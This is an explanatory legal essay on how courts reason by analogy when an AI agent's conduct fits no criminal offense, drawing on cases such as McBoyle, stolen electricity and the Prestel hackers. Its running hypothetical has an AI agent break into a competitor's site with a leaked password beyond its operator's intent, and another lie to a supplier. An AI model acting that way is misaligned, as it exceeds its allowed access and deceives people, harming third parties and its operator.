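# How courts reason by analogy when an AI agent's conduct fits no existing offense

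## What a criminal court may do when no offense fits

Criminal law punishes people, and its offenses describe what a person does and usually what that person meant or knew at the time. Before AI agents, legislatures rarely had reason to ask what should follow when something other than a person does the act. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step direction. It can log in to websites, run programs, spend money and send messages, and some of what it does would be a crime if a person did it.

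Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to collect competitors' prices. One competitor keeps its price list behind a login page. The agent finds an old password in a leaked file, uses it to log in and copies the list. An employee who did that on purpose would be guilty of computer intrusion in most countries, but no employee did it. The wholesaler, as the operator (the party that puts the agent to work), expected it to read public pages. The developer, the company that built the agent, had never heard of either firm. The agent is not a legal person, so a court cannot fine or imprison it.

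When an AI agent's conduct fits no existing offense, a criminal court can apply an old offense to it anyway, hold a person responsible for it, or acquit. Judges and lawmakers faced similar problems with stolen electricity, trading algorithms and self-driving cars. Lawyers argued over those largely by analogy, asking courts to treat a new case like a settled one because the two shared the features that justified the settled result. Such reasoning is routine in civil law, but constitutions and treaties forbid much of it in criminal law.

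### The act and the state of mind

Most crimes have two parts, which Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practicing lawyers, sets out in plain terms. One is the act, or sometimes a failure to act. The other is mens rea, the mental state that the offense requires. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute drew up for state legislatures, ranks the mental states in four levels, as Gervais and Nay note in *The Phantom Agent*. Here they are from most to least blameworthy, applied to the wholesaler:

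- Purpose, which most people call intention: the wholesaler tells the agent to break in.
- Knowledge: the wholesaler only wants the prices, but is practically certain that the agent will break in to get them.
- Recklessness: the wholesaler has watched the agent try leaked passwords on other sites, sees the risk, and starts it anyway.
- Negligence: the wholesaler never thought about it, though a careful business would have.

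Strict liability sits below all four and does not depend on intention or carelessness. A dairy that sells contaminated milk may commit a strict liability offense even if it took every precaution.

Offenses differ in the mental state they require. Most ordinary American criminal statutes require the defendant to know the facts that make the conduct criminal, according to Just Security, and some regulatory ones also require the defendant to know that the conduct was unlawful. Someone who deliberately avoids learning the facts can count as knowing them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against computer hacking, punishes a person who *intentionally* gets into a computer without authorization. So the negligent wholesaler commits no crime under it, and on an ordinary reading the reckless one doesn't either.

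### No punishment without law

Under the legality principle, a court may not punish anyone for conduct that was not a crime when it occurred. Nearly every legal system accepts this principle, but they differ in how much they think it rules out.

Germany has one of the strictest versions of this rule, in Article 103(2) of its constitution, the Basic Law. In its *Mutlangen* decision (1986), the Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that people should be able to foresee what conduct carries a threat of punishment, and that the legislature, rather than a judge, should decide what is punishable. From this it derived a ban on creating offenses by analogy, and it defined "analogy" broadly, as any application of a penal provision beyond its content. A provision can extend no further than the possible meaning of its words as a citizen would understand them. If the conduct falls outside that meaning,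 a criminal court must acquit, even where the conduct seems to deserve punishment, and leave the legislature to decide whether to close the gap.

The American federal rule originally rested on only the second of those reasons. Prosecutors in Connecticut had charged two men with libel over a newspaper report of May 1806 claiming that the president and Congress had secretly voted two million dollars for Napoleon. No federal statute made such a libel a crime. In *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal courts could not try it under judge-made common law. Congress "must first make an act a crime", attach a punishment and say which court has jurisdiction. The Court relied on the limited powers that the states had given the federal government, not on fair warning to newspapers, so its ruling left the states free to keep common-law crimes of their own.

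When a criminal statute is unclear, American courts also apply the rule of lenity, which resolves real doubt about the statute's meaning in the defendant's favor. Supreme Court justices have never settled how much doubt is enough. Some would apply the rule whenever a reasonable doubt remains after they have used the ordinary tools of interpretation. Others would apply it only to a "grievous" ambiguity, which courts almost never find in practice.

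Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights leaves judges more room. It too forbids reading criminal law broadly against the accused "by analogy", as the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) explains. But the "law" that must exist before the act includes case law as well as statutes, and courts can develop case law over time. The leading decision on how far they may do so is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995). An English jury had convicted S.W. of raping his wife in September 1990. Since 1736 English lawyers had repeated Sir Matthew Hale's statement that a husband could not commit that crime, although from 1949 on judges had made a growing number of exceptions. In March 1991, in another man's case, the Court of Appeal held that the immunity no longer existed. S.W. objected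 that the judges had changed the law about six months after his act.

S.W. lost. In a passage reproduced in the case digest *Criminal Law Change not retrospective*, the court held that Article 7 permits judges to clarify the law gradually, so long as the result is "consistent with the essence of the offence and could reasonably be foreseen". The court applied the foreseeability test loosely. On September 17, 1990, one day before S.W.'s act, the official law-reform body, the Law Commission, had finished a paper stating that a husband generally could not be convicted of raping his wife, subject to some exceptions. "Foreseeable" here therefore seems to mean that someone following the cases could have seen where the law was heading. A dissenting member of the European Commission of Human Rights, which heard such cases before the court did, thought that even a lawyer's advice would not have helped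 S.W. foresee the change. The dissent, available on Lexploria, said the change punished conduct that had never been an offense.

A prosecutor of AI cases could still make little use of S.W. The English judges had forty years of narrowing decisions to build on, and no such line of cases yet exists for AI agents. Lord Lane, who gave the Court of Appeal's judgment, also said that he was removing an outdated fiction and creating no new offense. Stretching the definition of a crime to reach a new kind of conduct is different. The Strasbourg court also sometimes finds that a conviction breached Article 7. In May 2026 its Grand Chamber reversed a chamber of the same court and found, by 11 votes to 6, that Turkey had breached the article by convicting a man of membership in an armed terrorist organization, as the ECBA's *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026) reports.

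Denmark is an exception because it openly allows courts to reason by analogy against a defendant. Section 1 of its Criminal Code permits punishment for an act that a statute makes criminal or for one wholly comparable to it. Danish courts rarely use this power, and Denmark is still bound by Article 7.

### The stolen airplane

Lawyers arguing by analogy start from a settled case and identify features it shares with the new one. They must then show that those features were the reason for the settled result, but they often skip this step. Any two cases share some features, so the similarity alone doesn't show that the new case should come out the same way.

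*McBoyle v. United States* illustrates each step and a court's refusal to take the last one. William McBoyle ran a commercial airport at Galena, Illinois. According to the government's evidence, in October 1926 he got a pilot he employed to steal a Waco airplane from a field at Ottawa, Illinois, altered its serial number, and had the pilot fly it to Guymon, Oklahoma. Prosecutors charged him under the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919, which made it a crime to move a stolen motor vehicle across state lines. The Act's definition of "motor vehicle" listed automobiles, trucks, wagons and motorcycles, then added "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". McBoyle was sentenced to three years in prison and fined $2,000.

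The statute clearly covered a stolen car. A car moves under its own power and carries people and goods, and those features mattered because a thief could drive it to another state, beyond the reach of the local police, within hours. An airplane shares these features and can cross a state line even faster. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit upheld the conviction in *McBoyle v. United States* (1930) largely on this ground. It reasoned that an airplane has a gasoline motor, carries passengers and freight, and "serves the same general purpose" as an automobile. The judges also found in dictionaries that the Latin *vehiculum* could mean a ship as well as a carriage. On their reading, the statute covered motorboats too.

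In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a conviction for transporting a stolen airplane under a federal vehicle-theft act. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes conceded that "vehicle" could mean something that flies, but wrote that in everyday speech the word calls up a thing moving on land. Everything Congress had listed by name also moves on land. Airplanes were well known when Congress passed the act in 1919, yet nobody had mentioned them in the reports or debates. Holmes admitted that thieves do not study statutes before they steal, but he still thought it reasonable to give the world fair warning in language that ordinary people understand. He would not extend the act "simply because it may seem to us that a similar policy applies", or on a guess that Congress would have used broader words if it had thought of airplanes.

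In that sentence, Holmes conceded the analogy but held that it was not enough in a criminal case. He did not deny that stealing airplanes was as bad as stealing cars, or that the same reasons applied. Case summaries such as LexPlug's *McBoyle v. United States* draw from the opinion the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in the defendant's favor, though Holmes never used the word "lenity". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motor Vehicle And Aircraft Theft*, Congress added aircraft to the act in 1945, so the gap Holmes left to the legislature stayed open for fourteen years.

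### Where reading ends and analogy begins

The Tenth Circuit judges thought they were reading the word "vehicle", not extending the statute by analogy. Hardly any judge announces that a defendant's conduct falls outside a statute's words and then convicts anyway. The ban on analogy therefore constrains judges only if somebody can say where a word's meaning stops, and people who know the language equally well disagree about that.

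Germany's sit-in cases show how badly reasoning by analogy can stretch an offense. The criminal code punishes anyone who coerces another person by "force" (*Gewalt*). Early in the twentieth century the courts took that to mean physical strength. Later they asked whether the act had an effect on the victim's body, so secretly drugging someone counted. By 1969 they accepted psychological pressure, such as a streetcar driver feels when people sit down on the tracks. Each step was a modest analogy to the one before, but by the end, protesters who had sat quietly in front of a missile depot in the early 1980s were guilty of coercion by force.

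The Constitutional Court split four to four in 1986 on whether that was a forbidden analogy. Four judges pointed out that *Gewalt* covers power and authority as well as violence, and that the protesters could have foreseen conviction from the existing case law. The other four considered the protesters completely passive and said the drivers had stopped because they respected human life or had orders to. Because of the tie, the court found no violation. In 1995 it reversed itself by five votes to three, as a teaching case from Humboldt University of Berlin recounts, although the text of the offense had not changed materially.

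A second German case closely resembles McBoyle. Police had stopped a driver for a traffic violation, and while an officer was leaning through the window to pull out the key, the driver reversed and dragged the officer a few meters. The Dresden courts convicted him of resisting an officer with a "weapon", following decades of settled precedent. In 2008 the Constitutional Court held that a car is not a weapon within any possible meaning of the word, and cited half a dozen dictionary definitions. Koch and Wirth (2009), in *Widerstand gegen Vollstreckungsbeamte unter Einsatz eines Pkw als „Waffe“*, went through the same definitions and concluded that some of them do cover a car used to attack someone. They added that ordinary speakers would call a baseball bat in a neo-Nazi's hand a weapon without hesitation. They also expected the ruling to change little, because the provision lets judges impose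 the heavier sentence in serious cases that it does not name, and the court itself had pointed to that option.

Koch and Wirth have the stronger argument about dictionaries, but their objection weakens the dictionary test more than it weakens the result. Holmes granted that the dictionary sense of "vehicle" was wide enough and acquitted anyway, because he asked what the statute would bring to an ordinary reader's mind. That question is vaguer, but it better fits the purpose of fair warning, and a defendant in an AI case will want the court to ask it. German judges faced a version of it three decades before McBoyle, when they had to decide whether electricity is a "thing" that someone can steal.

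### Two different gaps

McBoyle's case and the wholesaler's present different problems, though lawyers often discuss them as if they were the same. McBoyle's case has a wording gap. On the government's evidence, he knew the airplane was stolen and so had the guilty mind the statute required, but the statute's wording did not cover airplanes. The wholesaler's case has a mens rea gap, because the statutory wording easily covers its agent's entry into a computer without permission, but no person intended that entry.

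Wording gaps and mens rea gaps need different remedies. A legislature can close a wording gap by adding a word, as Congress did with aircraft. Adding "or by means of an AI agent" to a hacking statute would not close a mens rea gap, since the prosecutor would still have to show that somebody meant it to happen. A court that tries to close either gap by analogy runs into the legality principle. If it tries to close a mens rea gap this way, for example by calling the agent an employee, it also runs into the requirement of personal guilt. The Strasbourg court has drawn that requirement from Article 7 too. Its guide cites Italian cases in which the judges required mens rea, and found a violation where the state had confiscated land from companies that were never parties to the criminal proceedings.

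Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, separates crimes committed *with* AI from crimes committed *by* AI. An official who secretly corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it will strike hospitals commits a crime with AI, and intent is relatively easy to prove. A general who deploys a weapon after hearing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters has at least taken a known risk. A true mens rea gap remains in what the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch call a "hard AI crime", where nobody can trace responsibility back to any person's wrongful act. Coco adds that so many people help build and run these systems that it may be difficult to attribute the result to any one of them. He rejects punishing the AI itself and says most scholars do too.

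When no offense fits an AI agent's conduct, prosecutors can sometimes rely on what people knew beforehand. Just Security's example is *People v. Knoller*, a California case about two large dogs that killed a neighbor in the hallway of an apartment building. No one set the dogs on her, but there had been some thirty earlier incidents, and the owner knew she was not strong enough to hold them. Without considering the dogs' state of mind, the California Supreme Court held that awareness of endangering another person's life was enough for the mental state in second-degree murder. Companies have been harder to convict. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, although prosecutors argued that executives had known of the flaw. This approach also works only where recklessness is enough for the offense, as it is for some forms of homicide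 but generally not for computer intrusion under the CFAA.

### Borrowing someone else's act or mind

The other way to find a responsible person is attribution, a legal rule that counts one actor's conduct or knowledge as another's. Two such rules come up often in AI cases.

Respondeat superior holds an employer liable for what employees do within their job. American courts apply it to crimes as well as civil wrongs. A corporation has no mind, but it can be guilty of fraud because the doctrine attributes the employee's guilty state of mind to it. If an AI agent does the employee's work, there is no state of mind to attribute unless the court first agrees to treat the software's planning as one.

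An innocent agent is someone without guilt through whom another person commits a crime; the law treats that other person as having done the act. The sit-in litigation is an example. After the 1995 ruling, sitting in front of a car no longer counted as force against its driver. Germany's highest criminal court reasoned that the second driver in the line is still physically blocked by the first car. The Federal Constitutional Court (2011) accepted this in the case of a protester who sat down with about forty others on the road to an American airbase. The first driver's only lawful option was to stop, so the protesters had used him and his car as instruments against everyone behind. The court still sent the case back, because the lower court had given too little weight to freedom of assembly. A court can apply this doctrine to someone who sends an AI agent to steal, although it may not need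 to, since it can simply call the software a tool. The doctrine attributes one actor's act to another but doesn't supply the intention, which the wholesaler lacked, unlike the protesters, who meant to block the road.

Accomplice liability does not help either. It punishes those who help with someone else's crime, and in the wholesaler's case nobody has committed one.

The remaining option is strict liability, which removes the mens rea requirement. Courts are reluctant to read it into serious offenses on their own initiative. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), which Gervais and Nay discuss, the Supreme Court refused to do so for theft of government property. Gervais and Nay argue that the mens rea problem is smaller than it looks, because courts have never been able to observe intent directly. Courts instead infer it from circumstances and impute it to corporations. On this view, a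 court could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the humans behind the system. This argument treats inference and imputation alike. A defendant can rebut an inference with evidence about what he actually knew, but that evidence doesn't help him once a court imputes a state of mind to him by rule. Imputation may be tolerable for corporations, which can be fined but not imprisoned, though it's much harder to defend for an individual engineer.

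### Why civil courts have more room

A civil court hearing the competitor's claim against the wholesaler would face fewer of these limits. Neither Article 103(2) nor Article 7 governs an ordinary claim for damages, so a judge may extend an existing rule to a new situation and apply the extension to the parties in the case. Common-law judges built much of the law of negligence this way. A civil court also has no neutral option comparable to an acquittal, which leaves the defendant as he was. If it dismisses a damages claim, the loss stays with the victim, who may also have done nothing wrong.

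Civil law also depends less on mental states. Gervais and Nay give the example of contracts, where courts look to how a reasonable person would understand a party's words and conduct, whatever the party privately meant. American statutes on electronic commerce go further and recognize contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review, because the decision to use the system supplies the intent.

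Limits on criminal courts can also apply in cases labeled civil. Under Article 7, a state cannot escape the legality principle by calling a penalty civil, because the European Court of Human Rights also considers the nature of the offense and the severity of the penalty. In the United States, the CFAA is a criminal statute that also allows private lawsuits, and courts must give its words the same meaning in both kinds of case. A company sued by a competitor under the act can therefore invoke the rule of lenity even though nobody faces prison. The rule came up in such a suit when *Amazon v. Perplexity* reached the Ninth Circuit.

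## Stolen electricity, deceived machines and the first computer intruders

Courts in Europe had struggled with gaps in the wording of criminal laws for decades before William McBoyle's stolen airplane reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1931. Power companies had started to sell electricity, which nobody could pick up or carry off, and some people took it without paying. German and Dutch judges reached opposite results on much the same conduct. Similar problems arose later when people cheated machines that had replaced cashiers, and again when they logged in to computers with other people's passwords.

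### Is electricity a thing?

The German Criminal Code of 1871 defined theft as taking another person's movable "thing" (*Sache*) to keep it. German lawyers understood a thing as any physical object that fills space, whether solid, liquid or gas, so a person who secretly burned someone else's lighting gas was a thief. Forces did not count, so a person could steal water but not the power of a river. In 1896 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, held that electricity was not a thing and that taking it was therefore not theft, and it confirmed this in 1899. If such conduct deserved punishment, the legislature would have to pass a law against it.

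The Reichstag, the German parliament, did so the next year. The bill had its first reading on February 27, 1900, went to a committee of 14 members, passed its third reading on March 23 and became law on April 9, according to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Elektrizität*, an entry in an index to the parliamentary debates.

The legislators created a small separate offense beside theft, in the *Gesetz betr. die Bestrafung der Entziehung elektrischer Arbeit* (1900), instead of declaring electricity a thing. The law punishes anyone who draws someone else's electrical power from an installation through a conductor not meant for the regular supply, intending to appropriate the power unlawfully. Brodowski (2010), in *Strafbare Entziehung elektrischer Energie durch Aufladen eines Mobiltelefons*, notes that German law students learn this episode as the standard example of the ban on analogy.

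In 1921, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the theft conviction of a dentist in The Hague who had stopped his electricity meter from time to time so that he could use current for free. Under the Dutch code, theft involves taking a "good" (*goed*). The court observed that the theft provision exists to protect people's property and doesn't define a good. It concluded that electricity qualified because people can produce it, control it, pass it on to others and sell it, and the company loses what the user takes. The Philippine Supreme Court had reached the same result in *United States v. Ignacio Carlos* (1911), in which a customer ran a wire around his meter.

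Dutch law also has a legality principle, so that does not explain the difference. The difference comes partly from the wording. *Goed* can mean property in general, while the German civil code that took effect in 1900 expressly limits "things" to physical objects. The two courts also asked different questions. The German court asked what electricity is, while the Dutch court asked what theft law protects and whether electricity has the features that make other property worth protecting.

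German criminal lawyers depend on physics to decide whether electricity is a "thing" that can be stolen. *Recht und Elektrizität* (Hövermann, 2018) examines how lawyers brought scientific knowledge about electricity into the law, and how independent of other disciplines they could remain. Some German commentators now argue that electrons are matter, so the ordinary theft provision would cover electricity and the special offense is unnecessary. Brodowski answers that the electrons mostly shift about and largely balance out, while the taker uses up energy. He seems right, but a citizen of 1896 could hardly have worked that out from the word "thing".

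The Dutch question is better for testing whether an analogy holds, but Justice Holmes would not have convicted anyone based on the answer.

### From the electricity meter to the virtual amulet

Dommering (2013), in *De door het recht bestuurde wereld is altijd virtueel geweest*, traces how Dutch judges looked for a new limit once a good no longer had to be a physical object. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that a person could embezzle money in a bank account, because of the function such money has in society. In 1995 it held that a PIN code was not a good, since it was a combination of digits in somebody's mind. In 1996 it dealt with an employee who had taken home diskettes of company data and copied them. The court held that computer data were not a good either, because a person who has control of a good necessarily loses it when someone else gains control. Copying data leaves the original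 holder in control, so the price list that the wholesaler's AI agent copied would fail this test as well.

The court applied the test again in January 2012, to objects in the online game RuneScape. On September 6, 2007, two teenagers demanded a 13-year-old player's virtual coins and objects. When he refused, they took him to a house, beat and kicked him, threatened him with knives and forced him to log in. They then moved an amulet and a mask from his account to one of theirs. ABC News' *RuneScape* (2012) reported that the Supreme Court upheld one attacker's conviction, and TechSpot reported that his sentence was 144 hours of community service.

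The defense had argued that the amulet and mask were only data. The court answered that an object can have features of data and still be a good. The amulet and mask had real value to the players, who had earned them with time and effort. Inside the game, the victim had "actual and exclusive" control of them until the attackers took it from him. The court admitted that borderline cases would easily arise, and that their outcome would depend heavily on the circumstances and how the judge weighed them.

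Dommering objects that whether something counts as a good has become a question of fact for each trial judge, and that this damages legal certainty. On the same day, the court held that phone minutes and text-message credit were goods, relying on their social function rather than on control. So a defendant could not be sure which test would apply.

*Dutch Supreme Court 2012* also points out that the game's producer owned the amulet and the mask all along and lost nothing. The nearest settled case is perhaps that of someone who takes a library book from its borrower, which is theft even though the borrower never owned the book. But the library is then missing a book, while the producer of RuneScape still had everything on its own servers. The analogy with theft fits the players well but the owner badly, which matters because theft is an offense about other people's property.

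Dommering also doubts the original electricity analogy, because the voltage in the wires is available to every connected customer and no particular portion of it becomes anyone's when the lights go on. In his view, the dentist prevented the company from measuring his energy use more than he stole energy. On this account, the dentist's conduct looks more like cheating than theft, although he cheated a device rather than a person.

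### Machines that believe nothing

Fraud traditionally requires a victim who believes something false and acts on it, such as a shopkeeper who accepts a forged banknote. This requirement made fraud difficult to apply to cheating a device, because a vending machine that accepts a metal disc has no beliefs.

For a long time this hardly mattered, because theft covered the usual case. In 1887 an English court upheld a larceny conviction for using a metal disc to get a cigarette out of a machine. The cigarette was a physical thing, and the machine's owner had never agreed to exchange cigarettes for discs. Theft did not apply when a machine supplied a service. In *Davies v Flackett* (1973) a driver left an automated car park without paying after someone had raised the exit barrier. Prosecutors charged him with obtaining a financial advantage by deception, and the Divisional Court in London upheld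 his acquittal. English lawyers came to cite the case for the rule that nobody can deceive a machine, but it is rather weak authority for that, because the driver had told no lie that could have deceived a human attendant either.

Legislatures filled the gap in two different ways. Section 263a of the German Criminal Code, enacted in 1986, keeps the structure of fraud but doesn't require a human mistake, which a machine can't supply. Instead of causing a loss by misleading a person, the offender causes it by influencing the result of a data-processing operation. He can do so by writing a program incorrectly, entering false or incomplete data, using data without authorization, or interfering with the process in any other unauthorized way.

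The phrase "without authorization" proved hard to interpret. One question was whether a bank customer who withdraws more cash from a machine than his account allows uses his own card without authorization. Germany's highest criminal court held in 2001 that he does not commit computer fraud. It imagined a clerk in the machine's place who checks only what the machine checks, and a customer who presents a valid card and the right PIN tells such a clerk nothing false. The legislature had written section 263a so that courts would no longer need to find a deceived human, but the judges imagined one to keep the new offense close to ordinary fraud.

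The United Kingdom changed the offense more thoroughly. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or cause a loss, even if nobody believes it. Section 2(5) adds that a person can make a representation by submitting it to a system or device designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. Courts therefore don't have to decide whether a machine can believe something, because the offense now depends entirely on what the human did and thought.

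### The Prestel passwords

Before the Fraud Act, Parliament had already extended the English law of forgery to cover machines. A forger makes a false document intending that someone will accept it as genuine. The Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 treated inducing a machine to respond to a false "instrument" as inducing a person to accept it. The Act also defined "instrument" to include a disc, tape, sound track or other device on which information is "recorded or stored" by electronic means. A few years later, prosecutors who needed a charge against two computer hackers chose forgery.

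Prestel was an information service that British Telecom's customers reached by telephone from home computers. A customer typed a ten-digit identification number and a password, which Prestel checked against its records. Between October 1984 and January 1985, Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold repeatedly logged in with other people's numbers and passwords. They read information they had no right to see, altered stored data and ran up charges on customers' accounts. According to the House of Lords' *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988), they wanted to show off their skill more than to make money, and it never occurred to them that they might be committing forgery.

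Forgery requires making a false instrument, and it was not obvious what instrument the two hackers had made. The prosecution did not identify one before the trial, and the judge asked what it was at the end of the prosecution's evidence. The Crown eventually pointed to a small area of memory inside the Prestel computer. That area held the number and the password while the computer checked them, then cleared them. The Crown argued that the hackers, by typing, had turned this memory into a device on which information was recorded or stored. The judge left the question to the jury as one of fact, and in April 1986 the jury convicted both men on every count.

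The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in July 1987. Lord Lane said that the words "recorded or stored" suggest some permanence, while Prestel kept the password only for a moment. He also found the prosecution's theory circular, because the false instrument and the machine it supposedly deceived were the same piece of memory. He called the case a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into a statute that did not fit them. The hackers had dishonestly gained access to a data bank by a trick. That was not a crime, and he left it to Parliament to decide whether it should be.

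The House of Lords, then the highest court, agreed in April 1988 on the single ground that, in ordinary usage, to record or store something means to keep it for an appreciable time so that someone can retrieve it later.

Lord Lane ended the marital rape immunity in 1991, so he was not opposed to developing the criminal law. But rape was already a crime, while the forgery act did not mention the wrong in the Prestel case, entering a computer without permission. To punish it, the prosecution had to identify a forged object.

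Parliament responded with the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which made unauthorized access an offense in itself. A person is guilty if he causes a computer to perform any function in order to access a program or data, and knows that the access is unauthorized. More serious offenses cover access as a step toward another crime and unauthorized changes to data. Legislators left "computer" undefined because they expected the technology to change.

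### Refusing and extending compared

Extending an existing offense is faster in the case at hand. The Dutch dentist's conviction closed the gap on the day the court upheld it. Germany had no offense covering stolen electricity for about three and a half years after the first Reichsgericht ruling, although the bill took only six weeks. The Computer Misuse Act took effect about three years after the Court of Appeal cleared Gold and Schifreen. Those delays are tolerable, but Congress took fourteen years to add airplanes to the vehicle-theft act, and England went thirty-three years without a general answer to *Davies v Flackett*. A court that refuses to convict cannot know how long the legislature will take, and whatever people do in the meantime stays unpunished for good.

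Refusing to extend an offense by analogy gives defendants fairer warning than extending it, though the difference is smaller than one might expect. The dentist surely knew that he was cheating the power company, but he could not have learned from the code that this was theft. Later customers could learn it from his case. The RuneScape attackers have a weaker complaint, since nobody needs a ruling on virtual property to know that beating a child and threatening him with a knife is criminal. Gold and Schifreen have the strongest complaint of all these defendants. No English statute then made it a crime simply to enter a computer without permission, and a careful reader of the forgery act would not have guessed that typing a password could amount to making an instrument.

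New statutes have a surprisingly mixed record on precision, which should be their clear advantage over analogy. The German act of 1900 covers only electricity taken through a conductor "not intended" for the regular supply. A customer who stops his meter, as the Dutch dentist did, still draws current through the ordinary wires, so the act's wording apparently doesn't cover him, though he may be guilty of fraud. By 1908 the Reichstag was dissatisfied, and it adopted a resolution, recorded by the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek, asking the government for a bill to protect electrical energy more effectively.

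The old wording still causes trouble. In 2009 a German employer dismissed a worker for charging a mobile phone at work, which used about €0.00014 of electricity, and later withdrew the dismissal. Brodowski used the case to ask whether the worker had committed a crime. He found that, on a widespread reading, the answer could depend on whether the worker plugged in a forbidden device or it was already plugged in. He would instead ask whether the employer had provided the socket for general use. Brodowski still counts several hundred convictions a year for the offense.

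A narrow offense can also fail to cover later technology. Austria has its own provision on taking energy, but its Supreme Court, the OGH (1985), held that it did not cover people who watched cable television without paying, because a cable network neither converts nor supplies energy. The offense of misusing automatic machines did not apply either.

Broadly drafted laws last longer, but they leave judges to decide what the wording covers. The first important dispute under the Computer Misuse Act concerned a man who had entered a discount on a wholesaler's computerized till without permission. The trial judge acquitted him, believing that the act applied only when someone used one computer to break into another. In 1992 the Court of Appeal rejected that reading and held that "any computer" includes the one the offender is standing at. German judges also had to interpret a broad phrase, and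 they used their imaginary bank clerk to limit it.

Even so, legislation has an advantage over extending an existing offense, because Parliament could choose a mental state suited to the new offense. It chose knowledge that the access was unauthorized. Had the forgery theory succeeded, English hacking law would have been based on the mental state for forgery and a dispute about how long a memory chip must hold a password. Refusing to convict seems the better course for a criminal court when a legislature is likely to act within a few years, and the Prestel judges were right to take it.

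### Someone meant to do it

Nobody had to search for a guilty mind in these cases, because a human being had acted on purpose. The dispute was always about how to classify the act. The dentist stopped his meter to avoid paying, the teenagers wanted the amulet, and Gold and Schifreen typed in passwords they knew belonged to others.

The wholesaler's agent used somebody else's password to get into a competitor's website, much as the hackers had got into Prestel. The Computer Misuse Act now makes unauthorized access an offense, but only if a person knew that the access was unauthorized, and nobody at the wholesaler did.

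The fraud statutes leave a similar gap, because they were fixes for cases in which someone lies to a machine. Suppose the agent, trying to get a discount, tells a supplier that the wholesaler is a registered charity. A person now believes something false, as in the oldest kind of fraud. But under the Fraud Act the prosecutor must still find a person who dishonestly made that statement and knew that it was, or might be, untrue. Section 2(5) does not help, since it deals with statements that people make to machines.

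## Bots on other people's websites

A bot is a program that visits websites automatically. The person who runs it nearly always intends those visits, so disputes about bots have mostly been about whether the act itself was unlawful. Unlike the Prestel hackers, who entered a closed service, a bot often reads pages that the website shows to anybody, but the website's owner objects to who is reading them, how fast or for what purpose. American courts first tried to fit this conduct into property law and then into hacking law.

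### Trespass without land

Bidder's Edge ran a website where people could search many online auctions at once. By March 2000 it listed more than five million items, about 69 percent of them from eBay. Its crawler, a bot that works through a site page by page, copied eBay's listings into a database. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to search its site only when a customer ran a search, which would have put less load on eBay's computers, but the two companies could not agree on a license. In the autumn of 1999 eBay blocked 169 internet addresses that it believed the crawler was using. Bidder's Edge kept crawling the site by routing its requests through other computers.

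eBay sued for trespass to chattels, an old civil wrong that covers interference with someone's movable property short of taking it. The owner must show that the defendant intentionally interfered without permission, and that this caused damage. In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had little trouble with the interference, since eBay had told Bidder's Edge to stop. Damage was harder to find. Both sides agreed that the crawler visited about 100,000 times a day. By eBay's count that made up at most 1.53 percent of the requests it received, and by its opponent's count at most 1.11 percent. eBay could not point to any breakdown or extra cost that the crawler had caused.

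eBay compared the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots that a competitor sends into a store every day to check the prices. Judge Ronald Whyte rejected the comparison. To match the facts, the robots would have to be invisible, get in nobody's way and make up fewer than two in every hundred customers. A store also stands on land, which an owner can protect even against harmless intruders, while trespass to chattels requires harm. He banned the crawler anyway. If Bidder's Edge could do this, he reasoned, other companies would copy it, and together they might overwhelm the site.

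This is an odd reason to hold Bidder's Edge liable, because the harm would come mostly from companies that had not yet done anything. It is easier to accept in a civil injunction case, where the judge's job is to prevent future harm, but a criminal court could not convict someone for what imitators might do later.

Whyte had also remarked that even a small use of eBay's capacity deprived eBay of that capacity, and other companies adopted this argument. Intel used it against Kourosh Hamidi, a former engineer who had sent six mass emails criticizing its employment practices to as many as 35,000 employee addresses. Hamidi did not breach any security, although he switched computers to get around Intel's attempts to block him. His messages did not slow Intel's computers, but Intel complained that employees spent time reading them and that technical staff spent time trying to stop them.

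In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held 4–3 that none of this harmed the computers. The court compared the messages to an unpleasant letter, which may upset the reader without injuring the mailbox. Intel also couldn't count the cost of blocking the messages as harm, because a plaintiff could then turn any conduct into an injury by spending money to prevent it. The majority read the eBay ruling as resting on the threatened overload, and said that Whyte's broader remark, taken alone, misstated California law.

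Richard Epstein, a law professor writing for several industry groups, had asked the court to treat servers like land, so that any uninvited contact would be a trespass. He expected owners to keep allowing most contact because they benefit from it, and to negotiate licenses for the rest. Mark Lemley, writing for a group of law professors, answered that hundreds of millions of people would then need permission from everyone whose server their messages might pass through. The majority shared Lemley's doubts and warned, "Metaphor is a two-edged sword." It added that Epstein's analogy would not have helped Intel anyway. In California, electromagnetic waves that cross someone's land are not a trespass unless they damage it, so to find a trespass, a court would have to imagine the emails as tiny messengers running through the hallways of Intel's computers.

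A mailbox is a better analogy for an email server than land is. Both mailboxes and email servers exist to receive messages from strangers, and Intel's claim failed because of that feature.

After this decision, a website owner in California could use trespass against a bot only if the bot overloaded its computers. The wholesaler's AI agent, which copied a single price list, would have put almost no load on them. The CFAA, the federal hacking law, was more promising. A company can sue under it after losing at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of responding to an intrusion counts toward that sum. Facebook later relied on this rule to count the kind of staff time that had not helped Intel prove trespass.

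### Gates and promises

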